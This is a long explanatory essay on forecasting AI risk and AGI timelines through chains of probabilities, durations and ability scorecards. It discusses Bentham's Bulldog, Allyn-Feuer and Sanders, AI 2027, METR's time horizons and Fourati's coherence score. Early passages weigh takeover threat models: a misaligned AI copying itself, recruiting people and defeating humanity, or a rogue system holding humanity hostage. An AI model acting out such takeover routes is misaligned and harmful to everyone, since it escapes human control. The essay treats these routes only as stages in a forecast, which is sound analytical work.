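Bentham's Bulldog calls the resulting 2.6 percent risk insanely high. He thinks readers are more likely to die in an AI takeover than in a car crash, and urges them to consider working on alignment.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge, writing that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. He contrasted his estimate with Silver's forecast, arguing that once Trump had come through the first three stages, Trump was very likely to come through the rest. But if engineers have built misaligned agents and there have been no warnings, Bentham's Bulldog still sees no guarantee that everyone dies.

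Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger avoided the most obvious errors, but he argues that intending to condition on the earlier stages is not enough. He points to a passage in the review that recommends taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each stage by general uncertainty about such things rather than by the details of the case.

Harms shows the danger by reversing the chain. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027 and so on. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might consider a 99 percent chance of survival reasonable for that year. Applying that figure to all one hundred years gives a survival chance of 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37 percent, so the forecaster arrives at a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone without having learned anything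 about AI.

The mistake is using the same risk for every year, which ignores the evidence from having survived the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that superintelligence is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone each year. The risk in the first year is 1 percent, as in Harms's example. But each year that people survive makes it more likely that the AI is harmless, so the risk over the century is only about 10 percent. The effect is much smaller with five stages than with a hundred, so the example shows that the method can go badly wrong but doesn't show that it did here.

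Harms's specific objections are more useful. On ordinary training, he focuses on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. He argues that this method teaches a system to please its raters, so a system rated by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. He also doubts that companies will rely much on this method when they build superintelligence. After a reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general, Harms conceded that much of this part of his reply might fail.

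Harms objects that the estimate for the next stage is weakly conditioned on the previous one. Ordinary training has already failed by that point in the chain, yet the blogger's reasons for hope include directing the systems' drives through reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, which Harms considers part of ordinary training. He suggests combining the two stages into a single 91 percent chance that alignment works one way or another, which gives the same product but makes the blogger's confidence easier to see. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance that better methods work from 70 to 40 percent, the total risk would double to 5.2 percent.

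Bentham's Bulldog expects an AI to visibly attempt something terrible before it can succeed, and compares the likely reaction to the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms replies that countries still run nuclear plants and build new ones. He thinks governments would more likely respond to an AI-made bioweapon by taking over the research and racing one another. He lists five things that have to go right: the AI is frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80 percent chance, a figure Bentham's Bulldog had used to illustrate how probabilities multiply in a chain, the chance of all five is 33 percent instead of 60.

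Here Harms uses the method he criticizes. He divides survival into five stages, gives each a middling probability and gets a low answer. The stages also overlap, since people who notice an AI and unite to stop it have probably found it frightening. And the ban might not need to be permanent, because Bentham's Bulldog means one that slows development until researchers solve alignment. Even if we accept the 33 percent, the total risk rises only to 4.3 percent.

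The objection to the last stage affects the risk estimate least. Bentham's Bulldog notes that even John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world by intelligence alone. Harms answers that an ambitious AI could copy itself, earn money, recruit people and use laboratories, and that the earlier stages already assume nobody has stopped it. But even if the AI were certain to defeat humanity, rather than 80 percent likely to, the risk would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 percent.

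Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit a horrific act, one rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if most systems are aligned, or AI might gradually displace people without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately at 8 percent, about three times his figure for misalignment. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which outcome the 2.6 percent refers to.

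The same is true of the first stage. The blogger's 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a global ban, which the book recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if somebody builds it, so a ban would not prove them wrong. Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss frightens them, and if they do build it, things might still turn out fine.

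Regrouping the original figures into two stages, and counting a shutdown after near misses as not building superintelligence, gives a 36 percent chance that people build it and a 7.2 percent risk if they do. The product is still 2.6 percent. Harms says anyone who puts the risk from superintelligence, once built, below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed. With this grouping, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is above that threshold. Using two stages would change his forecast only if he gave a risk much different from 7 percent when asked directly about a superintelligence that nobody stops.

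## The arrival of transformative AI estimated as a chain

Carlsmith's chain gives the arrival of advanced AI a single probability, which his reviewers put between 10 and 90 percent. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divide a stricter version of this stage into ten steps and get 0.4 percent. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges had put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Despite their low estimate, both expected astonishing progress in AI by 2043.

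### Ten stages to 2043

The contest asked about AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable work at about the cost of human labor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that such systems must be at work on a large scale by January 1, 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including any robot body and a share of training costs. Vehicles that took over every driving job would not meet this definition, nor would an AI as intelligent as a person that cost too much to replace most workers.

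Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier stages hold.

| Stage | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
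| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The chain includes the second stage because people learn most jobs through years of practice, one attempt after another. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés in a row, improving after each, any faster than a human chef can. If AI with human ability arrived in the late 2030s and learned at human speed, it would still be learning those jobs in 2043.

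The third stage lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, which would have cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 chips. The cost has to fall by a factor of 40,000 to reach $25 an hour. They expect better hardware to cut the cost by a factor of 100 at most, so the AI would also have to use far less computation than a brain. They consider this possible but unlikely.

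Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider seven equally likely levels of need for chips and power, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. Averaged over these levels, the chance of making enough chips is 51 percent and the chance of building enough power plants is 57 percent. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 29 percent. But an AI that needs a huge number of chips also needs a huge amount of electricity, so the two largely succeed or fail together. They correctly account for this by multiplying the two chances within each level and then averaging the results, which gives 46 percent.

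### Their defense of the method

Ten stages at 80 percent each would give a product of only 11 percent, and a product of 50 percent requires about 93 percent per stage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a chain this long almost always gives a low answer, and they ask whether their framework is a trick. They discuss Silver's forecast and warn against overlooking other routes or using unconditional probabilities.

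They say their stages are generic about the route to transformative AI, and none requires a particular algorithm or type of robot. They make one specific claim, that the AI will run on semiconductor chips and electricity, and defend it at length.

They say that several of their figures differ from their unconditional estimates. In a world on its way to transformative AI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also expect more regulation, a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics. Changes in both directions suggest that they did condition. However, they mostly give only the direction of each change, so a reader can't tell whether they changed the figures enough, which Yudkowsky doubts people can do.

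As a further check, they apply the same stages to 2100 and get 41 percent. Learning speed no longer matters with so much time, and the estimate for chips and power rises to 99 percent. This answers the charge that they avoid high probabilities on principle, but it doesn't show that the 2043 figures are right. The first two of those, 60 and 40 percent, are each explained in a summary that begins "Hard to say," and both look like the middling guesses that Yudkowsky warns about.

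The result also surprised them, because they had expected something below 10 percent but not a fraction of one percent. They decided to trust the chain over their intuition. In an appendix they argue that 0.4 percent is less extreme than it seems, because the future could fall short of transformative AI in so many ways. They list 20 such futures and two in which it arrives, which would suggest a starting estimate of 9 percent. They concede that someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could start from 91 percent. Soares found the same problem in Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps.

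### Which stages are necessary

Critics questioned the paper's stages in an online discussion, where Sanders answered many of them. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric, the sum has a 50 percent chance of being above average, while the chance that all five are is 3 percent. A chain leaves out the compensation that a scorecard allows, such as better algorithms making up for expensive chips or a more intelligent AI managing with a clumsier robot.

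Sanders replied that conditional probabilities deal with this problem. The critic disagreed. Conditioning can make good robots more likely once the algorithms exist, but every future without good enough robots still counts as a failure in the chain, even if the AI is so capable that it doesn't need them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some compensation within stages, since their 16 percent comes from combining a range of possible software needs with a range of possible hardware improvements. The objection is stronger when it concerns compensation between stages.

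On robots, for example, critics argued that an AI could hire people to do physical work, or use existing robot bodies if it controlled them well enough. Sanders answered that an economy in which an AI is the chief executive and everyone else still goes to work has not automated nearly all jobs. He also doubted that existing robot bodies are good enough, because many people would gladly steer robots remotely for low pay, but hardly any company employs them to do so. He is right that the contest's definition requires physical work to be automated, but the required quality of the robots isn't necessarily fixed.

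Faster learning is harder to defend as a necessary condition. Critics pointed out that language models take in far more text in a few months than a person reads in a lifetime, that thousands of copies can practice at the same time, and that once one copy has learned a skill, all the others can have it. Sanders agreed with most of this but expected trouble where practice is slow and expensive. Self-driving cars took longer to learn than teenagers do, despite billions of dollars of investment. He also said that this stage would not be an obstacle if AI of human ability already existed, and that it matters more the later such AI arrives. Faster learning is therefore necessary only in some futures, and Sanders was open to giving the stage a higher probability.

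The next table shows how the forecast changes if a reader drops some of the stages and keeps the other probabilities.

| Stages dropped | Forecast for 2043 |
|---|---|
| Robots | 0.7% |
| All five derailments | 1.1% |
| Robots and faster learning | 1.7% |
| Robots and the $25 limit | 4.2% |
| Robots, the $25 limit, and chips and power | 9.0% |

The last two rows come from a critic who thought the contest was really about AI that threatens humanity. An AI could threaten humanity while costing far more than $25 an hour. The 0.4 and 9 percent figures are then estimates for different outcomes, and both could be right.

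Even for the strict outcome, the 16 percent depends heavily on the comparison with the brain. One critic noted that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. If driving takes one percent of a human brain, the brain estimate implies that it needs at least 10¹⁸ per second, 10,000 times what the cars used. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind, because the cars were still much worse than people in unfamiliar situations. He said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the stage's probability. That would raise the whole forecast to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent.

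### Whether AI would speed up its own arrival

Several critics thought the probabilities for the later stages didn't sufficiently reflect success in the earlier ones. If cheap AI can already do most mental work, it can help design chips, robots and factories, and investors will be eager to fund them. A severe depression also seems less likely then.

Sanders replied that an AI can't help build the chips needed to create it. Only its predecessors can, and he expected them to be expensive or uneven. If AI automated half the work at a laboratory with 400 employees, the staff could do the work of 800, which he considered useful but not revolutionary. Researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He also argued that the world already has millions of clever people who could work on AI and don't, so the limit is what investors will spend. A critic answered that an AI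 worker that cost as much as a human would be worth much more, since it could work day and night and be copied instantly. Sanders thought he and his critics probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself.

The five derailment stages together give a 62 percent chance that something stops AI that was otherwise on course. One critic argued that this doesn't fit the rest of the chain. If the first five stages have only a 1 percent chance of being complete by 2043, then in the cases where they do meet the deadline, they will probably meet it only just, leaving hardly any time for a derailment.

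Sanders clarified that the derailments could happen at any time before transformative AI arrives. The first five stages give the probability that it would arrive if nothing went badly wrong, and the other five give the probability that nothing does. On this reading, derailment is more likely if transformative AI would otherwise arrive late, because a three-year delay is then enough to miss the deadline. This only partly removes the contradiction, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the risks of war and regulation on the grounds that governments will react to human-level AI. If it arrives late, governments have only a few years to react before the deadline.

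The critic also objected to the figure for war, which depends mainly on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips were made in 2023. The critic argued that Taiwan would probably matter less by the time industry had expanded chip production as much as the fifth stage requires. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the figure might be too pessimistic.

The same critic asked why the chain includes surprises that slow AI down but none that speed it up. An international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI or an investment boom might still bring about transformative AI after progress had fallen behind. If each of these three independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the forecast rises from 0.4 to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it rises to about 3 percent. Sanders accepted that the paper had given no separate probability to such cases and that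 including them was very reasonable. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and it assumes a lot, since a single event would have to make up for every stage that was behind schedule. But when the main route has a probability of 1 percent, even unlikely alternatives can contribute most of the total.

### The stages in late 2026

The forecast does not resolve until 2043, but there is already evidence on some of the stages. The best evidence is on software and comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

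METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR updated its estimates in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Growing from one hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes eleven doublings, or about 3.3 years at the faster rate and 6.4 years at the slower one. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

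The time horizons come mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress elsewhere is less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

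This pattern supports part of what each side said in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too cautious if they expected slow learning to hold back programming, but the difficulty they predicted for work with slow feedback remains.

| Stage | Figure in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Moved in favor, most clearly for software |
| Faster learning | 40% | Moved in favor where a computer can check the answer, unresolved elsewhere |
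| Under $25 an hour | 16% | Met for some work on a computer, unresolved for nearly all work |
| Robots | 60% | Unresolved |
| Chips and power | 46% | Unresolved |
| No derailment (five stages) | 38% | Intact so far, with 16 years left |

No stage is complete, because each concerns nearly all human work. For tasks done on a computer, the cost stage is the closest to complete. A critic noted in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that as much computation as a brain performs would cost $1 million an hour. At that rate, a ten-hour programming task would cost $10 million, compared with $250 at $25 an hour. Nobody pays anything like $10 million for a model to write a program, so either such work needs much less computation than a brain performs, or the estimate is too high. The cost of an AI that could do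 every job remains uncertain in both cases.

METR's results provide little evidence about robots, except that better software may reduce how good the bodies need to be. The chips and power required depend on the number of AI workers as well as on their ability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that AI would need between 30 and 3,000 one-gigawatt power plants to do 10 percent of the world's work, or the work of about 500 million people, even with chips 100 times as efficient as those of 2023. The lower figure is about what California generates and is clearly achievable by 2043, while the upper one is six times what the whole United States generated when they wrote. If AI needs less computation, this stage and the cost stage both become more likely.

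AI progress has accelerated since 2023, so nothing has derailed it yet. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the 38 percent chance of avoiding derailment to about 45 percent. The increase is probably smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to regulate or fight over AI mainly when it comes close to replacing workers. Faster progress could therefore make regulation more likely, though it could also leave governments less time to regulate.

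METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides new evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development, based on unusual access to a leading AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. According to this summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

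Outsiders can't check this properly. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. The finding still counts against the expectation that AI would change the pace of research only gradually. It doesn't directly contradict Sanders, who allowed for a doubling of a laboratory's output and thought it would not be enough. It also doesn't show that AI can speed up the construction of a chip factory.

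The stages now look more closely connected than the table of ten probabilities suggests. If AI of human ability arrives by 2030, it has 13 years to learn jobs at human speed, companies have longer to build factories, and a three-year delay does no harm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers who expect an early arrival to reduce the derailment risks substantially. Suppose a reader raises the first five figures to 90, 80, 40, 70 and 60 percent and the chance of no derailment to 60 percent. The forecast rises from 0.4 to 7 percent, although only one of the first five figures has more than doubled. This is just an example, but it shows how much a single common cause, an earlier arrival of capable AI, can change the product.

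The outcome in 2043 will help judge the 0.4 percent estimate mainly if transformative AI has arrived by then. Its arrival would favor an estimate of 10 percent over one of 0.4 percent by a ratio of 25 to 1, while its absence would favor the 0.4 percent estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

### Adding durations

A chain can also consist of lengths of time. The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers at a leading AI company. One version starts with the date when AI masters a set of benchmark tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and the real job, such as the need to work on larger projects or without quick feedback.

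Errors don't compound in a sum of durations as they do in a product of probabilities. If a forecaster makes each of ten durations a fifth too long, the total is also a fifth too long, but making each of ten probabilities a fifth too low reduces the product to about a ninth of the correct figure. An extra gap of six months delays the arrival by six months, whereas an extra stage at 50 percent halves the probability. A skeptic therefore can't make the outcome look almost impossible just by adding a few short steps. The sum also gives a probability for every deadline, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed a second set of figures for 2100. When asked about 2053, Sanders could offer only a quick guess of 3 percent.

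It is also easier to include AI's effect on later stages. Suppose there are five gaps of 12 months each. If closing each gap makes the remaining work 25 percent faster, the total falls from five years to about three years and four months.

Adding durations assumes that every gap will close eventually, so the forecaster must account separately for the possibility of a ban or a technical dead end. It also assumes that people work on the gaps one after another, so the total is too long if they work on several at once. The estimate also depends strongly on how fast the forecaster expects progress to accelerate.

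*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, directs much of its criticism at the assumption that time horizons may grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The doublings then take 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 60 months. The horizon therefore exceeds any given length within five years, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today or how capable it needs to become.

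titotal considers the arguments for such a curve conceptually flawed. He also argues that the alternative curve, which the model calls exponential, is not really exponential, that the model leaves out important variables, and that the version with gaps is worse than the simpler one that extends the trend in time horizons. What worries him most is that people have made major decisions about their lives on the basis of the model.

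Other readers agreed with much of this. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author, when trying out the code, set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is also favorable to the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

The modelers helped titotal with his questions. They conceded that the model has significant flaws but defended it as the "least bad" one available. They argued that publishing it lets others see where the estimates come from and improve on them. titotal acknowledges that none of them gave 2027 as a median forecast, only as a plausible year. Eli Lifland, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's chain, released a revised model in June 2025. According to titotal, it addressed some of the objections, but most still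 applied. Another forecaster, who had commented on a draft of the critique, used METR's data to build a separate forecast with a median of 2030 and less than a 10 percent chance of 2027.

The *AI 2027* team still relies on METR's measure, which it called the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. So far, events have not been slower than the team's scenario. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario.

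This supports the scenario's dates but doesn't establish its superexponential curve. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, which could result from either superexponential growth or a single increase in pace. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to companies spending more on training by trial and error, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 when that spending can no longer rise so quickly. Superexponential growth would instead keep shortening the doubling time, so METR's next few measurements should help distinguish the two explanations.

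Even if AI matches the best programmers before 2030, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043 could still be right. The *AI 2027* model stops at an AI that can write software, but their chain also requires machines that can do physical work, at $25 an hour, in enough numbers to change the world economy.

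## General AI measured by a score

A forecaster can measure how much of human intelligence AI already has instead of estimating when future steps will happen. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with a scorecard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and a system counts as AGI only at 100 percent.

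The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
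|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning from experience | 0 | 0 |
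| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly, without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights did well in the prediction studies, where researchers could compare the totals with results. General AI has no such result to compare a score with, so the choice of weights is part of the definition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to cognitive abilities and half to sensory and motor ones. Under those weights, a system that scored 57 percent on the cognitive half and 10 percent on the sensory and motor half would get about 34 percent overall.

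Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. People have argued publicly about newer models without using scores. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes one such argument, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Marcus then based his own argument on the ten requirements in a bet of his rather than on the ten abilities.

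### How a total can hide a gap

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90 percent overall but 0 on memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits a score set by the lowest component better than one that adds the components together.

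Adding up ability scores is less misleading when measuring people than when measuring AI systems. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so a high total seldom includes a zero. AI systems have much more uneven abilities, so how their scores are combined matters more.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a sum lets strong abilities compensate for a missing one. His alternative uses generalized means, a family of averages that differ in how much compensation they allow. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalized mean with exponent p is

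M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + ... + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Lower values of p therefore give the weakest abilities more influence.

Take a system that scores 90 percent on nine abilities and something lower on memory storage.

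| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of mean also affects which improvements are worth making. Suppose memory stands at 10 and the developers can add ten points to one ability. The arithmetic mean rises by one point whether they improve mathematics or memory. The geometric mean rises from 72 to 73 if they improve mathematics and to 77 if they improve memory. The minimum rises only if they improve memory.

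Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, rather than the mean for a single p. He starts from a total of 58 percent for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table of abilities.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Generalized mean with p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
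| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because its score for memory storage is 0. Fourati gets 16 percent because he replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean 0. The choice of floor is arbitrary. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8 percent, and one a thousand times larger would double it to about 31 percent. He also simulates a future model that scores 30 percent for memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is roughly 55 percent.

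As evidence for the coherence score, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on that test. But coherence and ARC-AGI-2 scores could diverge. A system with no memory storage could in principle solve all the puzzles, but its coherence score could not exceed about 38 percent, even with perfect scores for the other nine abilities. By late October 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5 percent.

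An engineer born deaf might score 0 for auditory processing and 100 for everything else. The engineer's coherence score would also be 38 percent, although the engineer plainly has general intelligence. The coherence score makes nearly every ability necessary, while the sum makes none necessary. A better measure would be based on a separate judgment of whether each ability is necessary, and the case for requiring memory storage is much stronger than the case for requiring hearing.

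The same choice comes up within each ability. GPT-5's 70 percent for reasoning is a weighted sum of five narrower scores, one of which is 0. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19 percent, and an unweighted one to 5 percent. Under a strict geometric mean, splitting an ability into more tests creates more chances of a zero, much as adding stages to a chain gives a skeptic more places to put a low number.

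The choice of mean can even change how systems rank. Fourati also applies his method to 17 published benchmarks. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58 percent to 57, but trails on the harmonic mean, about 11 percent to 17, because it scored only 1 percent on a set of hard contest problems and 3.5 percent on a test of reading computer screens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67 percent on these benchmarks, which isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24 percent because the benchmarks include no test of lasting memory. Fourati says that no such percentage measures progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

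### Supplying a missing ability

A system may not need an ability if something else can do the same job. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions" and consider brittle. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it very long inputs, such as all the code of a program, and for its tendency to invent facts by letting it search a database. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

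METR's time horizons for software engineering tasks have since kept growing, which gives some reason to doubt that the workarounds are so limited. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent. He highly doubts that it would reach 100 percent.

Whether help such as a file of notes should count depends on the outcome being forecast. It shouldn't count if the outcome is what a model can do by itself. But to do a bookkeeper's job, an AI system must be able to use what it learned last week, and a file of notes might be enough for that. The solar paint example broadened a condition in the same way, so that the paint could succeed without lasting ten years.

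Several systems together can also cover more abilities than any one of them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that voice models from Sesame AI, a startup, were far better than those of the leading companies, and that Anthropic's Claude models made up facts far less often than GPT-5. A company could combine these strengths, but in 2025 it could not have added long-term memory storage this way because, according to the paper, that still needed a breakthrough.

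AI might also transform an economy while failing some of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they list dangerous systems that could arrive before AGI, including one that can design a pandemic virus. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that AI could speed up research, robotics and the technology industry enough to be transformative, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. An AI with a perfect score might still not transform an economy, because the ten abilities leave out all physical skill and, Todd suspects, people also rely on abilities that are hard to test.

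### Questions that require every test

Forecasting questions about AGI involve the same choice, and in some of them a strong result on one test cannot make up for failing another. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will appear, and the betting site Manifold copies its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single unified software system has to pass every test on a list, including a two-hour conversation by text, image and sound with judges who are trying to tell it from a person. Two systems that each passed half of the tests would not count, so the answer is the date on which one system passes its last remaining test.

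In late October 2026, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a forecast of November 8, 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast had been June 2033 a year earlier and was still April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, so most of the change came within eight months. A separate Metaculus question about a "weakly general" system, which uses a different list of tests, had a forecast of September 2027. Headlines about "the Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore differ by three years, depending on which question they refer to.

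The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a definition that mixes the two methods. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only on 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It can cost up to five times as much as a human worker. Strong performance on some tasks can therefore offset weakness on others in the same occupation, but not weakness in another occupation.

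In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by 2050 most of the survey's panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median superforecaster expected this by 2047. Both dates assume that this agreement happens before 2100, which each group considered 80 percent likely. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance only around 2057. These dates are later than Metaculus's 2030 partly because the definitions differ and partly because different people were asked.

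### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even larger gap between the answers to two questions, though the answers should be similar. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50 percent chance, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

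| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one of its kind. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, held another in 2024 and said in its *FAQ* that the results would come "soon".

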